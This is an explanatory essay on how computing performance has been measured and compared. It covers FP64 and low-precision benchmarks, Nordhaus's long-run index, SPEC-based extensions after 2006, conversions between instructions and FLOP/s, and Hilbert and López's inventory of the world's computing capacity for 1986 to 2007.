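El Capitan scored 16.7 exaFLOP/s on HPL-MxP, about 960 times its HPCG result. HPL-MxP scores are based on the number of operations Linpack would need, so this result means that El Capitan reached an equally accurate answer 9.2 times as fast as with Linpack. It does not mean that the machine can do 16.7 exaFLOP/s of 64-bit arithmetic.

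The order of the machines changes too. LineShine leads on Linpack but comes fourth on HPL-MxP, where its rate is only 3.6 times its Linpack rate because it has no separate circuits for low-precision arithmetic. For CHIE-4, which Japan's SoftBank built from Nvidia B200s, the HPL-MxP rate is 24.4 times the Linpack rate. LineShine is therefore 16 times as fast as CHIE-4 on Linpack but only 2.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP. Japan's Fugaku is ninth on Linpack but third on HPCG. It reached 16.0 petaFLOP/s on HPCG, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).

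### Two kinds of exaflop

Nvidia's white paper on the H100 advertises a 256-chip system as delivering "one exaFLOP", which is its peak rate for sparse FP8. The peak is about 0.5 exaFLOP/s for dense FP8, 0.25 for dense BF16 and 0.017 (17 petaFLOP/s) for FP64. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that the 100th machine on the November list sustained 22.74 petaFLOP/s on Linpack. The fifth machine reached one exaFLOP/s on the same benchmark, but the Nvidia system would not make the top 100.

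The difference in hardware suggests that the two figures measure different things. Lockwood's *El Capitan* counts 44,544 accelerators in that machine when it entered the list in November 2024 with a Linpack speed of 1.742 exaFLOP/s. That is about 25,600 accelerators per exaFLOP/s, a hundred times as many as in Nvidia's system.

No single factor converts 64-bit speeds to 8-bit speeds, because the ratio differs from chip to chip. An H100's FP8 rate is 30 times its best FP64 rate, and for Blackwell Ultra the ratio is in the thousands. Multiplying LineShine's Linpack speed by 30 would probably give a far too high estimate of its value for AI, since it gained only a factor of 3.6 from mixed precision. A fair comparison needs both machines' rates in the format that the job requires. Epoch AI's H100-equivalents use 8-bit rates throughout, and US export rules multiply a chip's rate by the bit width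 so that a low-precision rate does not count for more than a high-precision one.

### How AI training moved to fewer bits

Neural networks tolerate rounding errors because training consists of many small, approximate corrections. Researchers mostly trained in FP32 until the V100's tensor cores made FP16 much faster. But FP16 rounds anything smaller than about 3 × 10^-8 to zero, and many training corrections are that small. BF16 can hold numbers as small as about 10^-38. *Tensor precision / Data types*, a guide for engineers by saforem2, describes training large language models in FP16 as extremely difficult and BF16 as much more stable.

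Low-precision training still uses some 32-bit numbers. The next BF16 number above 1 is 1.0078, so adding a correction of 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1, however many times the program repeats the addition. Developers therefore usually keep a master copy of the weights in FP32 and do the matrix multiplications, which are most of the computation, with fewer bits.

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) tracked the adoption of number formats by having a language model read technical reports and published code. FP16 and BF16 were each used in half of new models after about three years and became the default within five. In May 2025, BF16 was near the end of its cycle and FP8 was just emerging. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had trained its V3 model largely in FP8 in 2024. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it would become standard by about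 2028, and 4-bit training might follow if developers can keep it stable.

Epoch AI could identify the number format for only 272 of 837 notable models, and many of the best-known recent models are missing. Early adopters tend to train unusually large models, so companies at the frontier may have moved to FP8 sooner than the public record suggests. The automated method made eight errors on 194 hand-labelled cases, a much smaller problem than the missing models.

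These changes make chips appear to have improved faster than their circuits did. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 had an FP32 peak of 10.6 teraFLOP/s. The H100's dense FP8 peak, six years later, is 187 times as high. The increase has three parts:

187 ≈ 6.3 (same format, ordinary units) × 7.4 (tensor cores) × 4 (32 bits to 8)

The factor of 6.3 matches Epoch AI's finding that speed in a fixed format has grown by 36% a year, since six years of growth at that rate gives 1.36^6, or about 6.3. The full factor of 187 works out to growth of 139% a year. Across many chips, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that switching from FP32 to 16-bit tensor cores brought a tenfold gain on top of the underlying trend.

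Format alone therefore accounts for a factor of 4 out of 187, or two of the seven and a half doublings. This is probably an underestimate, because shorter number formats also make large tensor cores practical. On the H100, tensor cores make 64-bit arithmetic only 2 times faster but 16-bit arithmetic 7.4 times faster. If the whole 16-bit speedup from tensor cores counts as a gain from format, the factor is about 30.

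Nvidia's breakdown of the speedup from the A100 to the H100 is similar. The H100 is about six times as fast because it has 22% more processing blocks, each block does twice as much per cycle, the clock is about 1.3 times as fast, and using FP8 doubles the rate. Without the change of format, it would be about three times as fast.

Someone training a neural network benefits from the whole gain if the model learns equally well with fewer bits, but a climate scientist whose simulation needs 64-bit numbers gets very little of it. A chip that already works with 4-bit numbers can halve their length only twice more before it reaches a single bit, so a forecast that extends the past decade's growth relies on a source of speed that has nearly run out.

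## Joining different measures into one series across eras

A series that covers both mechanical adding machines and modern servers has to change its measure along the way, because an adding machine cannot run SPEC's programs and the time a server takes to add two numbers is a poor measure of its usefulness. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, built such a series for 253 devices, from pencil and paper in 1850 to the personal computers of 2006.

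One unit on Nordhaus's scale is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80. Nordhaus calls this unit one "computation per second", although the person takes 7 seconds to do one addition. The VAX-11/780, the industry's "1 MIPS" machine, rates about 150 million units.

| Measure | Period |
|---|---|
| Time to add two numbers | Up to about 1944 |
| Instructions or operations per second | 1944 to the 1980s |
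| Knight's formula | 1944 to 1972 |
| Moravec's formula | Nearly all computers since 1940, and some earlier devices |
| Dhrystone | 1984 to 1990 |
| SPEC | From 1993 |

The earliest figures are the least reliable. Nordhaus found data on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered only 12 of them reasonably reliable, and estimates for early machines differ by up to a factor of three. Many of the machines could not multiply, so Nordhaus assumed that their operators multiplied by repeated addition.

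The operator's skill also affects the result. In a 1909 test by Burroughs, which made adding machines, a clerk took nine minutes to add figures by hand and a minute and a half by machine. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a champion abacus user took an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, while the US Army's best electric calculator operator took 120. Nordhaus estimates that the champion was about 4.5 times as fast as a person working by hand. Someone who had just passed Japan's lowest abacus licensing exam was only about 10% faster than a person working by hand.

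### Moravec's and Knight's formulas

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, defined a machine's power as the amount of information it produces per second. Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, an earlier draft of the study, explains that information here means surprise. An outcome with probability p carries −log2(p) bits, so picking one of 1,024 equally likely positions in memory carries 10 bits. The formula in the 2007 study is

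power = [6 + log2(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × add time + multiply time)/8]

with memory and word length in bits and times in seconds. The top line approximates the information in one operation. The bottom line is the average time per operation, if a machine does seven additions for every multiplication.

For a person working by hand, Nordhaus lists a memory of 3.3 bits, which is one decimal digit. A five-digit number has about 16.6 bits, so the formula gives

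(6 + 1.7 + 8.3) / [(7 × 7 + 80)/8] = 16 / 16.1 ≈ 1.

The same calculation works for a Dell personal computer with a 1.7-gigahertz clock. The economist Ray Fair timed one for Nordhaus, and it did a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60. That is 0.315 nanoseconds per addition and 0.6 per multiplication. If the computer had 32-bit words and 512 megabytes of memory, or 2^32 bits, its power was

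(6 + 32 + 16) / [(7 × 0.315 + 0.6)/8 nanoseconds] = 54 / 0.351 nanoseconds ≈ 1.5 × 10^11.

Memory makes very little difference to this result. Doubling the memory adds 1 to the 54, or 2%, while doubling the speed of both operations doubles the power. If the Dell had only 32 bits of memory, enough for a single number, it could run almost no useful programs, but the formula would still give it half its original power, because the top line would fall only from 54 to 27.

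Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation published another formula in 1966, based on the mix of operations in 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs. Nordhaus prints it in 2007 as

index = 10^6 × [(word length − 7) × memory] / [calculation time + input-output time].

Here memory counts as much as speed, so a machine with 1,024 times as much memory scores 1,024 times as high. Nordhaus's 2002 draft has the same expression with a square root over the whole fraction, which reduces the gain to a factor of 32. The Dell would gain 19% from the same increase in memory under Moravec's formula. The two versions of Knight's index differ so much that at least one of them is probably misprinted, and anyone using the index should check Knight's original articles.

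### Linking one measure to the next

Statisticians join two measures by finding a machine that has a result on both, a method called chain-linking. Here is an example with three invented machines and two invented benchmarks, where a higher score is better:

| Machine | Adding test | Office test |
|---|---|---|
| X (1950) | 10 | Cannot run it |
| Y (1975) | 2,000 | 4 |
| Z (2000) | No result | 800 |

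Machine Y is 200 times as fast as X on the adding test, and Z is 200 times as fast as Y on the office test. Multiplying the two ratios puts Z at 200 × 200 = 40,000 times the speed of X, although no test compares X and Z directly.

Suppose the statistician uses machine W, also from 1975, instead of Y. W also scores 2,000 on the adding test, but it has more memory and scores 10 on the office test. Z is only 80 times as fast as W on the office test, so the total falls to 200 × 80 = 16,000. Every measurement in both chains is correct, but the totals differ because the method assumes that the ratio between the two test scores is the same for every machine, and Y and W are equally good at adding but not at office work.

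Real benchmarks differ in the same way. Nordhaus compared two tests of office software, WorldBench and SYSmark98, on the same 30 personal computers, sold over 11 months from December 1998. Performance per dollar improved by 27% a year on WorldBench and 46% a year on SYSmark98. The publishers could not explain the difference. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar rose about 180-fold on a linked series of WorldBench tests and about 490-fold on Nordhaus's own index, though the two covered different sets of machines.

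Errors in the links multiply. If five links were each too high by a factor of two, the total would be too high by a factor of 32. Correcting that error would lower the average growth in speed over the whole of Nordhaus's index only from 20% to 17% a year, but over a single decade it could account for most of the measured growth.

Nordhaus used the Dell to check for drift in the whole chain. The computer's speed is 4.1 × 10^11 times manual speed on the chained index, and Nordhaus reports 4.7 × 10^11 from Fair's timings. These figures would agree closely, but the formula as printed gives only about 1.5 × 10^11 for those timings, and no realistic amount of memory would close the gap. On that figure, the index is too high by a factor of 2.7, which is still small compared with a rise by a factor of hundreds of billions. The check covers only addition and multiplication, so it cannot show whether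 the index is accurate for the more complex tasks in modern benchmarks.

### Growth since 1850

From 1850 to 2006, computing speed rose by a factor of about 2 × 10^12. The inflation-adjusted price of a computation fell by a factor of 7 × 10^12. The price relative to wages fell ten times as much, by a factor of 7 × 10^13, because an hour's pay bought about ten times as many goods in 2006 as in 1850.

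Nearly all of this came after the Second World War. Before 1945 the real price of computation fell by about 0.6% a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. It then fell by 36% a year until 1955. The postwar decline was slowest in the decade from 1975, at 19% a year, and fastest in the decade after that, at 52%. (Nordhaus reports these as logarithmic rates, so the 36% appears as 45.1.) The break in the trend fits best at 1944, although that year is statistically indistinguishable from the years on either side.

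The break appears in addition speed alone, so it was not created by Nordhaus's switch from addition times to new measures at about the same date. ENIAC's 5,000 additions per second were 35,000 times the manual rate, while the best machines before the war were 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Nordhaus also found that addition speed grew at nearly the same rate as the full index between 1900 and 1978.

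Estimates differ more for the years before the break. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, estimated that mechanical and electromechanical calculators had become a thousand times as fast as manual methods by 1940. Nordhaus estimates that the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps a tenfold improvement over a skilled clerk. The lower figure is probably better, because Nordhaus started from Moravec's data, found little documentation and some errors, and went back to the original sources.

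### Why Nordhaus could not build an ideal index

An ideal index would weight each task by its value to users. Suppose accounts make up 80% of the value of a company's computing and simulations make up 20%. A new computer does the accounts twice as fast and the simulations ten times as fast. Weighted by value, the gain is 2^0.8 × 10^0.2, or about 2.8. A benchmark that weighted the tasks equally would show a gain of (2 × 10)^0.5, or about 4.5.

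Such an index requires data on what people used computers for in each period and what each use was worth. Nordhaus found virtually no information on either. New tasks cause a further problem because they have no earlier price. Nobody could buy face recognition in 1900, for example. In theory, an economist would use the price at which the last buyer gives up, but nobody can observe it. Nordhaus considers the instruction mixes from computer centres' records the closest anyone came to the ideal, but they weighted instructions by frequency rather than value.

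Nordhaus argues that the index, if anything, understates progress. Each benchmark contains only tasks that computers of its time could manage, so the series leaves out the gain from doing tasks that used to be impossible. The price series also counts the price of the whole computer as the price of computation. In late 2005, the processor in an $809 Dell cost $218, and much of the rest paid for disks, ports, software and the case. On the other hand, a 2 × 10^12-fold gain in speed does not make people 2 × 10^12 times better off. Nordhaus expects that as computation became cheaper, people used it for less and less valuable things.

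### The series after 2006

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the series to 2022 by linking three SPEC suites, from 2000, 2006 and 2017. A Cisco server scored 83 on the 2006 integer speed test and 9.86 on the 2017 version, so they multiplied every 2017 integer speed score by 83/9.86, or about 8.4. For floating-point speed, the same server gives a factor of only 1.3. To reach back to the 1992 suite, they also used a Sun computer that ran different operating systems in the two tests. SPEC offers no such conversion, and Coyle and Hampton accept that their converted scores are estimates.

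They tracked SPEC's speed and throughput scores separately and give the growth of each in base-10 logarithms, which correspond to these annual rates:

| Measure | 1998–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer speed | 33% | 17% | 9% |
| Integer throughput | 32% | 42% | 20% |
| Floating-point speed | 36% | 25% | 14% |
| Floating-point throughput | 22% | 39% | 19% |

Until about 2004, smaller transistors used less power, so manufacturers could fit more of them on a chip and run them faster without overheating the chip. When that stopped, clock speeds levelled off and manufacturers added more cores. Extra cores let a chip run more jobs at once but do little for a job that cannot be divided. Between 2005 and 2015, integer throughput rose about 33-fold and integer speed about fivefold. Anyone who extends Nordhaus's single line past 2005 has to choose between throughput and speed.

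The cost of computation on ordinary processors (CPUs) fell by 36% a year from 2000 to 2005, 19% a year from 2005 to 2015 and only 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. The last figure averages four benchmarks with differing results, including a 15% annual rise in cost on the floating-point speed test. It also depends on where the periods begin and end. When Coyle and Hampton moved the breaks to 2006, 2013 and 2017, they found no significant fall between 2013 and 2017, then a fall of 14% a year. So the decline may have paused and then resumed, though more slowly than before 2013. They could match prices to only 200 to 300 results per benchmark, and SPEC's sample is mostly servers.

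Graphics processors (GPUs) make the slowdown look milder. Using Epoch AI's data, Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of 32-bit arithmetic on GPUs fell by 28% a year from 2006 to 2015 and 17% a year after that. To combine GPUs with CPUs, they needed to know how much computing people did on each, and there was no such data. They tried three assumptions about the GPU share:

| GPU share by the end of the period | Annual fall in combined cost, 2015–2022 |
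|---|---|
| 5% | 4% |
| 45% (its share of TOP500 performance) | 13% |
| 50% | 17% |

With the largest assumed share, the slowdown almost disappears, because the combined cost had been falling by 19% a year in the previous decade. The size of the slowdown therefore depends mostly on an assumed weight, and Nordhaus also lacked this kind of information. The combined index mixes peak rates for GPUs with measured benchmark scores for CPUs. Because it uses 32-bit rates, it leaves out the gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats, which accounted for much of the improvement for AI.

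Cloud computing adds another kind of price, the hourly rent for a machine. Coyle and Hampton tracked two popular types of Amazon server in Britain and adjusted their rents for inflation and performance. Rents fell fastest around late 2013, when competitors entered the market, and more slowly from the middle of the decade. Competition can lower rents even if chips don't improve, so this series is less direct evidence of technical progress.

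### The Cray 1 and a phone

Even when two machines have run the same benchmarks, the ratio of their speeds can differ from one benchmark to another. Roy Longbottom's *Cray 1 Supercomputer Performance Comparisons With Home Computers Phones and Tablets* compares the 1978 supercomputer with a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) and a mid-priced phone. It uses three old benchmarks: Livermore Loops, which consists of 24 short pieces of scientific code; an early, small version of Linpack; and the floating-point parts of Whetstone. The speeds are in megaFLOP/s on a single core.

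| Benchmark | Cray 1 | Raspberry Pi (2012) | Phone (2021) | Pi / Cray | Phone / Cray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore Loops, average | 11.9 | 55 | 1,468 | 4.6 | 123 |
| Linpack | 27 | 42 | 1,986 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Whetstone | About 6 | 94 | 905 | 15.7 | 151 |

The phone is 74, 123 or 151 times as fast as the Cray, depending on the benchmark. With eight copies of Whetstone running at once, the ratio rises to 757, because the phone has several cores and the Cray only one. The ratio varies even more between benchmarks for the Raspberry Pi, and is ten times as high on Whetstone as on Linpack.

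The Cray did best on long rows of numbers that it could process in a steady stream, and it could feed the result of a multiplication straight into an addition. Linpack benefits from these features, unlike ordinary Whetstone. The Cray's Whetstone speed is also less certain than the others, because Longbottom estimated it from a later Cray. The speed ratio between machines can differ from one benchmark to another, even though all three benchmarks give results in megaFLOP/s.

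### Why IPS and FLOP/s have no fixed exchange rate

Converting instructions into floating-point operations is harder still, because the number of operations per instruction depends on the program and the chip. A word processor executes billions of instructions but hardly any floating-point operations. The simple processor that added up the stamps and envelope did two floating-point operations in six instructions. One tensor core on an H100 does 1,024 floating-point operations per clock cycle with 16-bit numbers.

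In a 2008 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom compared computers' MIPS with their FLOP/s on the Linpack benchmark. The logarithms of the two measures had a correlation of 0.79. On average, FLOP/s rose as MIPS to the power of 0.89, slightly less than in proportion. But the ratio of FLOP/s to MIPS varied between computers by at least a factor of 100.

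AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has used this relationship to treat the two units as similar. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, gives it as

megaFLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

and applies it to Moravec's estimate for the human brain, 10^8 MIPS. The result is 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about a third of the number of instructions per second. Grace acknowledges that the units are not directly comparable but considers rough equality precise enough. Computing per dollar was improving tenfold about every four years, so an error of a factor of three would shift a forecast by only about two years.

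This argument works for the average computer as long as hardware improves that quickly. For an individual machine, a hundredfold range covers eight years of progress at Grace's pace, which may also have been too optimistic. *Trends in the cost of computing* (AI Impacts, 2015, with later data) found that the cheapest hardware improved tenfold only every 10 to 16 years between about 2011 and 2017. At that rate, the same range covers 20 to 32 years.

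AI Impacts also found that MIPS and FLOP/s per dollar had grown at similar rates in recent decades, with estimates of 3.5 to 4 years for a tenfold gain. This supports using either unit to measure growth over that period, but it doesn't provide a way to convert MIPS to FLOP/s. Over longer periods, the growth rates differ. Sandberg and Bostrom found a tenfold gain every 5.6 years in MIPS per dollar and every 7.7 years in Linpack speed per dollar. At those rates, MIPS per dollar would grow 29 times as much as Linpack speed per dollar over 30 years.

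The conversion rate between instructions and floating-point operations can change an estimate. AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* first estimated from spending that the world had between 7.5 × 10^19 and 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2015. It then raised the lower limit to 2 × 10^20 because Hilbert and López had counted that many instructions per second in 2007, a measure it described as "similar to FLOPS". If an instruction is equivalent to 0.37 of a floating-point operation or less, that count gives no reason to raise the limit. Nordhaus's figures imply a rate of about 0.32, since his study uses 475 units per FLOP/s as a rough conversion for supercomputers and the VAX's rating works out to 150 units per instruction per second.

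Grace's formula gives different FLOP/s totals for the world's computers depending on how the instructions are divided among them. For a computer with 10,000 MIPS, it gives about 8,400 megaFLOP/s, or 0.84 FLOP per instruction. If the world's 2 × 10^20 instructions per second all came from such computers, they would equal 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Treating the total as one giant computer gives 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 14 times lower. The first method is the sensible one, but it requires knowing what kinds of machine make up the total.

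The economist Brad DeLong (2026), in *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, compares Hilbert and López's instruction counts with the trillions of operations per second (TOPS) of his home computers, without converting between the two. He estimates that the whole world in 1986 had a tenth as much computing power as those computers. Chip makers usually quote TOPS as a peak rate for very low-precision numbers, so the comparison makes modern machines look faster than they would be at running 1986 software.

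Sandberg and Bostrom's formula relating MIPS to FLOP/s is least reliable for AI chips. They tested how the relationship changed over time with data from 1970 to 2000, before programmers widely used graphics chips for general calculation. They thought FLOP/s might start to grow faster than MIPS if designers concentrated on heavy calculation, as in graphics cards. Tensor cores are an extreme case of this, so using the formula to convert an AI chip's instruction rate to FLOP/s would miss most of its arithmetic.

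## The 1986–2007 inventory of the world's computers

Nordhaus compared individual machines. An estimate of the whole world's computing also needs a count of the machines, and a common scale for devices as different as pocket calculators and supercomputers. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López attempted such an estimate for 1986 to 2007. They published the first results in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011) and explained their choices in more detail in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information* (2012). They drew on more than 1,100 sources, about 300 of them for computing.

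### How they counted

Hilbert and López first listed the types of device that compute. They then estimated how many of each type existed in a given year, assigned each type a speed, multiplied and added:

world capacity = sum over all types of (number of devices × speed of one device)

Hilbert and López divided the devices into two groups. General-purpose computers do whatever their users choose. This group includes personal computers, servers and mainframes, supercomputers, videogame consoles, mobile phones and pocket calculators. Application-specific computers do a fixed job inside another machine. Of these, they counted three kinds: graphics processors, which control what appears on a screen; microcontrollers, which run equipment such as microwave ovens and parts of cars; and digital signal processors, which convert between analogue and digital signals in devices such as modems and CD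 players. A PC can contain both types, because its main processor counts as general-purpose and its graphics card as application-specific.

They estimated the number of devices from databases from international organisations, market research and manufacturers' sales figures. They interpolated missing years and looked for a middle value when sources disagreed. For countries without their own data, they used one typical profile for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and another for the rest of the world.

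They measured speed in MIPS on version 1.1 of Dhrystone, the small test that rates a machine against a VAX. Speeds changed so quickly that they had to keep track of when people had bought each device. Suppose people buy a million computers of 10 MIPS in one year and two million of 20 MIPS in the next, and throw none away. The stock is then

1 million × 10 + 2 million × 20 = 50 million MIPS.

Giving all three million machines the newer speed would produce 60 million, which is 20% too high.

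Hilbert and López meant their list of general-purpose computers to be complete, but they included only three common kinds of application-specific computers. They wanted to show that application-specific computers had more capacity than general-purpose ones, and those three kinds were enough for that.

### Totals and growth rates

The totals come from the 2012 paper and the general-purpose figures from the 2011 paper, all in instructions per second.

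| | 1986 | 1993 | 2000 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computers | 730 × 10^12 | 22.5 × 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 196 × 10^18 |
| General-purpose only | 300 × 10^12 | 4.4 × 10^15 | 0.29 × 10^18 | 6.4 × 10^18 |
| General-purpose share | 41% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

Total capacity rose by a factor of about 109 between 2000 and 2007. The seventh root of 109 is 1.95, so the average growth was 95% a year. The same calculation gives the other rates:

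| | 1986–1993 | 1993–2000 | 2000–2007 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 47% | 82% | 56% | 61% |
| Application-specific | 71% | 88% | 100% | 86% |
| All computers | 63% | 87% | 95% | 81% |

Growth in general-purpose computing slowed after 2000, while application-specific capacity doubled every year. Whether the world's computing was speeding up or slowing down in those years therefore depends on the group measured.

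The abstract of the 2011 paper gives the growth of general-purpose computing as 58% a year, and the 2012 paper gives 61%. The body of the 2011 paper makes clear that the lower figure is growth per person. The world's population grew by about 1.5% a year, and 1.61 divided by 1.015 is about 1.58. The two rates for application-specific computers, 83% and 86%, differ for the same reason. Naik quotes the per-person rates, 58% and 83%, as growth in total capacity. Over 21 years, general-purpose capacity grew about 21,000-fold in total and 15,500-fold per person.

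Hilbert and López also compared the capacity of general-purpose computers in each year with their combined capacity in all earlier years since 1977. By 2007, this ratio was about 60%, which is what steady growth of 60% a year produces. If this year's capacity is 1, last year's was 1/1.6, the year before's was 1/1.6², and so on. The earlier years add up to 1/0.6, so this year's capacity is 60% of their sum. The ratio was about 40% until the early 1990s and peaked at 88% in 1998.

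### Which devices had the capacity

Pocket calculators had 41% of the world's general-purpose computing capacity in 1986, more than any other type of device. Each was very slow, but there were a great many. By 2000, personal computers had 86%. Their share fell to 66% in 2007 as the shares of videogame consoles and mobile phones grew.

Calculators had 41% of the world's general-purpose computing capacity in 1986, and game consoles had 25% in 2007. Science News' *The numbers prove it* reports both figures as shares of all computing. Calculators had about 17% of total capacity in 1986, when microcontrollers had about half, and consoles had less than 1% in 2007.

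These are also shares of installed capacity, which is what the devices could do if they ran all the time. To estimate use, Hilbert and López multiplied the capacity of each type by the share of the day for which people used it. They assumed, for example, that company servers were in use for about a third of the time. For 2007 this changes the picture considerably:

| Device | Share of installed capacity | Share after adjusting for hours of use |
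|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 66% | 52% |
| Videogame consoles | 25% | 20% |
| Mobile phones and handheld organisers | 6% | 13% |
| Servers and mainframes | 3% | 11% |
| Supercomputers | 0.3% | 4% |
| Pocket calculators | 0.03% | 0% |

Naik's notes swap the installed shares of supercomputers and calculators, which cannot be right. Hilbert and López put total use at 6–9% of installed capacity. If supercomputers had only 0.03% of installed capacity, they would account for at most about 0.5% of use even if they never stopped running, well short of their 4% share.

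The adjustment is crude, because a processor does very little while its user reads a page or types. Hilbert and López had no data on how heavily each device's processor was used during its hours of use. They point out that this overstates the computing done by mobile phones, which are on for long periods but mostly idle, relative to supercomputers.

### How much depends on graphics processors

Graphics processors had 97% of application-specific capacity in 2007. They could perform about 184 × 10^18 instructions per second, or 94% of the world's total of 196 × 10^18. All other devices, from microcontrollers to supercomputers, accounted for about 12 × 10^18.

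The inventory is in Dhrystone MIPS, but manufacturers did not rate graphics processors that way. In the second part of their 2012 article, Hilbert and López explain that FLOP/s was the standard measure for supercomputers and graphics processors, and that they converted it to MIPS. The article does not include the conversion factor. It refers readers to an appendix of about 300 pages, López and Hilbert (2012), *Methodological and Statistical Background*, whose Section E lists the sources and assumptions for computing.

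The conversion factor between FLOPS and IPS matters a great deal for graphics processors but hardly at all for supercomputers, which had about 0.01% of total computing power. The rough conversions that AI Impacts and Nordhaus used differ threefold, and the ratio varies far more between individual computers.

The next table shows how the results change if graphics processors were slower or faster than Hilbert and López assumed. The growth rates use the unadjusted 1986 total, because graphics processors accounted for at most about 6% of it.

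| True speed of graphics processors | World total in 2007 (IPS) | General-purpose share | Annual growth since 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out entirely | 12 × 10^18 | 53% | 59% |
| One-tenth of their figure | 31 × 10^18 | 21% | 66% |
| One-third of their figure | 74 × 10^18 | 9% | 73% |
| Their figure | 196 × 10^18 | 3% | 81% |
| Three times their figure | 565 × 10^18 | 1% | 91% |

The total changes almost in proportion to the conversion factor. The annual growth rate changes less because the error is spread over 21 years, but it still ranges from 73% to 91% if the conversion factor could be three times too high or too low.

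The fall in the general-purpose share from 41% to 3% comes entirely from graphics processors. Without them, the share would have risen to 53%. The true share could have stayed at 41% only if Hilbert and López overstated the speed of graphics processors about 50-fold, which seems too large an error for an average over many chips. The share probably did fall, but the 3% figure is far less certain than it looks. Their more modest claim, that application-specific computers had the greater capacity, depends very little on graphics processors. Microcontrollers and signal processors alone had about 5.7 × 10^18 instructions per second, against 6.4 × 10^18 for all general-purpose machines, and the sample left out many other kinds of embedded chip.

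Even with a perfect conversion factor, the total would not measure how fast the world's computers could run ordinary software. A graphics processor is fast because it does similar calculations for many parts of an image at once. In 2007 the world's graphics cards had 29 times the capacity of its general-purpose computers, but they could not have run its spreadsheets and web servers 29 times as fast. The total of 196 × 10^18 is therefore the better figure for how much arithmetic the world's chips could do, and the general-purpose figure of 6.4 × 10^18 is better for questions about ordinary software. In later estimates, Naik extrapolated from the general-purpose figure and AI Impacts used the total, which is 31 times as high.

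### Why they used MIPS

Hilbert and López chose MIPS because it was by far the most common rating in the 1980s and 1990s, and collectors such as Longbottom and Nordhaus had already gathered the data. They did not argue that it was the best measure. SPEC had changed its programs too often to give a consistent series. They considered their computing estimates less solid than those for storage and communication, because computing has no universally accepted unit like the bit, which information theory provides for the other two.

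Using Dhrystone 1.1 may have exaggerated growth, because better compilers raised its scores on unchanged hardware, by a factor of 2.3 in Barber's test. If the 2007 ratings included all of that gain and the 1986 ratings none of it, general-purpose capacity really grew by about 55% a year instead of 61%. The effect is probably smaller, since some compilers already optimised heavily in the 1980s.

Hilbert and López acknowledge that their estimates also leave out progress in software. A better algorithm does the same task with fewer instructions, so a 1-MIPS computer could do things in 2007 that it could not have done in 1986. They note that doubling an algorithm's speed is equivalent to about a year and a half of hardware progress at the rate they measured.

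Hilbert and López did correct their storage estimates for software. They assumed that people stored video uncompressed in 1986 and that compression had made it 60 times smaller by 2007, so they counted a megabyte of disk space in 1986 as a sixtieth of a megabyte in 2007. A similar correction for computing would require knowing how often PCs, phones and supercomputers did each task, such as sorting lists or multiplying matrices, and how much faster each task had become. They knew of no such statistics. If the average task came to need half as many instructions over the 21 years, useful general-purpose capacity grew by about 66% a year, which would roughly cancel a Dhrystone error of the size given above.

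### Why nobody seems to have repeated it

No comparable inventory of all the world's computers seems to have followed. Two later updates did not cover computing. Hilbert's *Information & Communication Quantity* extended the storage and communication estimates to 2014, and a further update in 2017 covered telecommunications in 168 countries.

The two groups of computers have since merged, which is part of the difficulty. Hilbert and López could treat a graphics processor as a device with a fixed job. Programmers now use the same kind of chip for scientific simulations and AI, so it would belong with the general-purpose computers. Moving it there would break the series where most of the capacity lies.

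The common unit has also become less useful, because most computing capacity is now in chips for which Dhrystone is irrelevant. Manufacturers rate those chips in several number formats. A new inventory would have to choose one, and for some chips that choice changes the peak rate more than tenfold.

Good counts of devices are also harder to get now. A researcher in 2007 could learn a lot from sales of PCs, consoles and phones. Much of today's capacity is in data centres whose owners do not publish what they have installed, and some design chips for their own use, which do not appear in ordinary sales figures. The Chip Letter's estimate of the world's computing resources used the TOP500 list and public clouds but left out servers in private data centres.

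Market researchers sell some of the missing data, but outsiders often cannot check it. Hilbert and López had this problem even with storage, which is easier to count than computing power. They estimated that digital devices had 363 exabytes (363 × 10^18 bytes) of storage in 2007, while IDC, a market-research firm, had estimated 264. They could not fully explain the gap because IDC's sources and assumptions were confidential. AI Impacts later estimated the combined capacity of the world's GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips) at about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, with a range of 1.4 to 7.8 × 10^21. It relied on consulting firms' figures for the size of the GPU market, and warned that the firms' unclear methods could change the result substantially in either direction.

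## Estimating world capacity from spending on hardware

In February 2014 Naik guessed that the world's computers could do 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s if they all ran at full capacity. He started from Hilbert and López's inventory for 2007, but only the bottom of his range follows from it. Their total of 196 × 10^18 instructions per second had grown by 81% a year since 1986 and by 95% a year since 2000. At those rates it would have reached between 1.2 and 2.1 × 10^22 by 2014. Reaching 10^24 would have taken growth of about 240% a year. Naik noted that the conversion from instructions to FLOP/s still needed work, and that running every machine at full capacity would take a prohibitive amount of energy.

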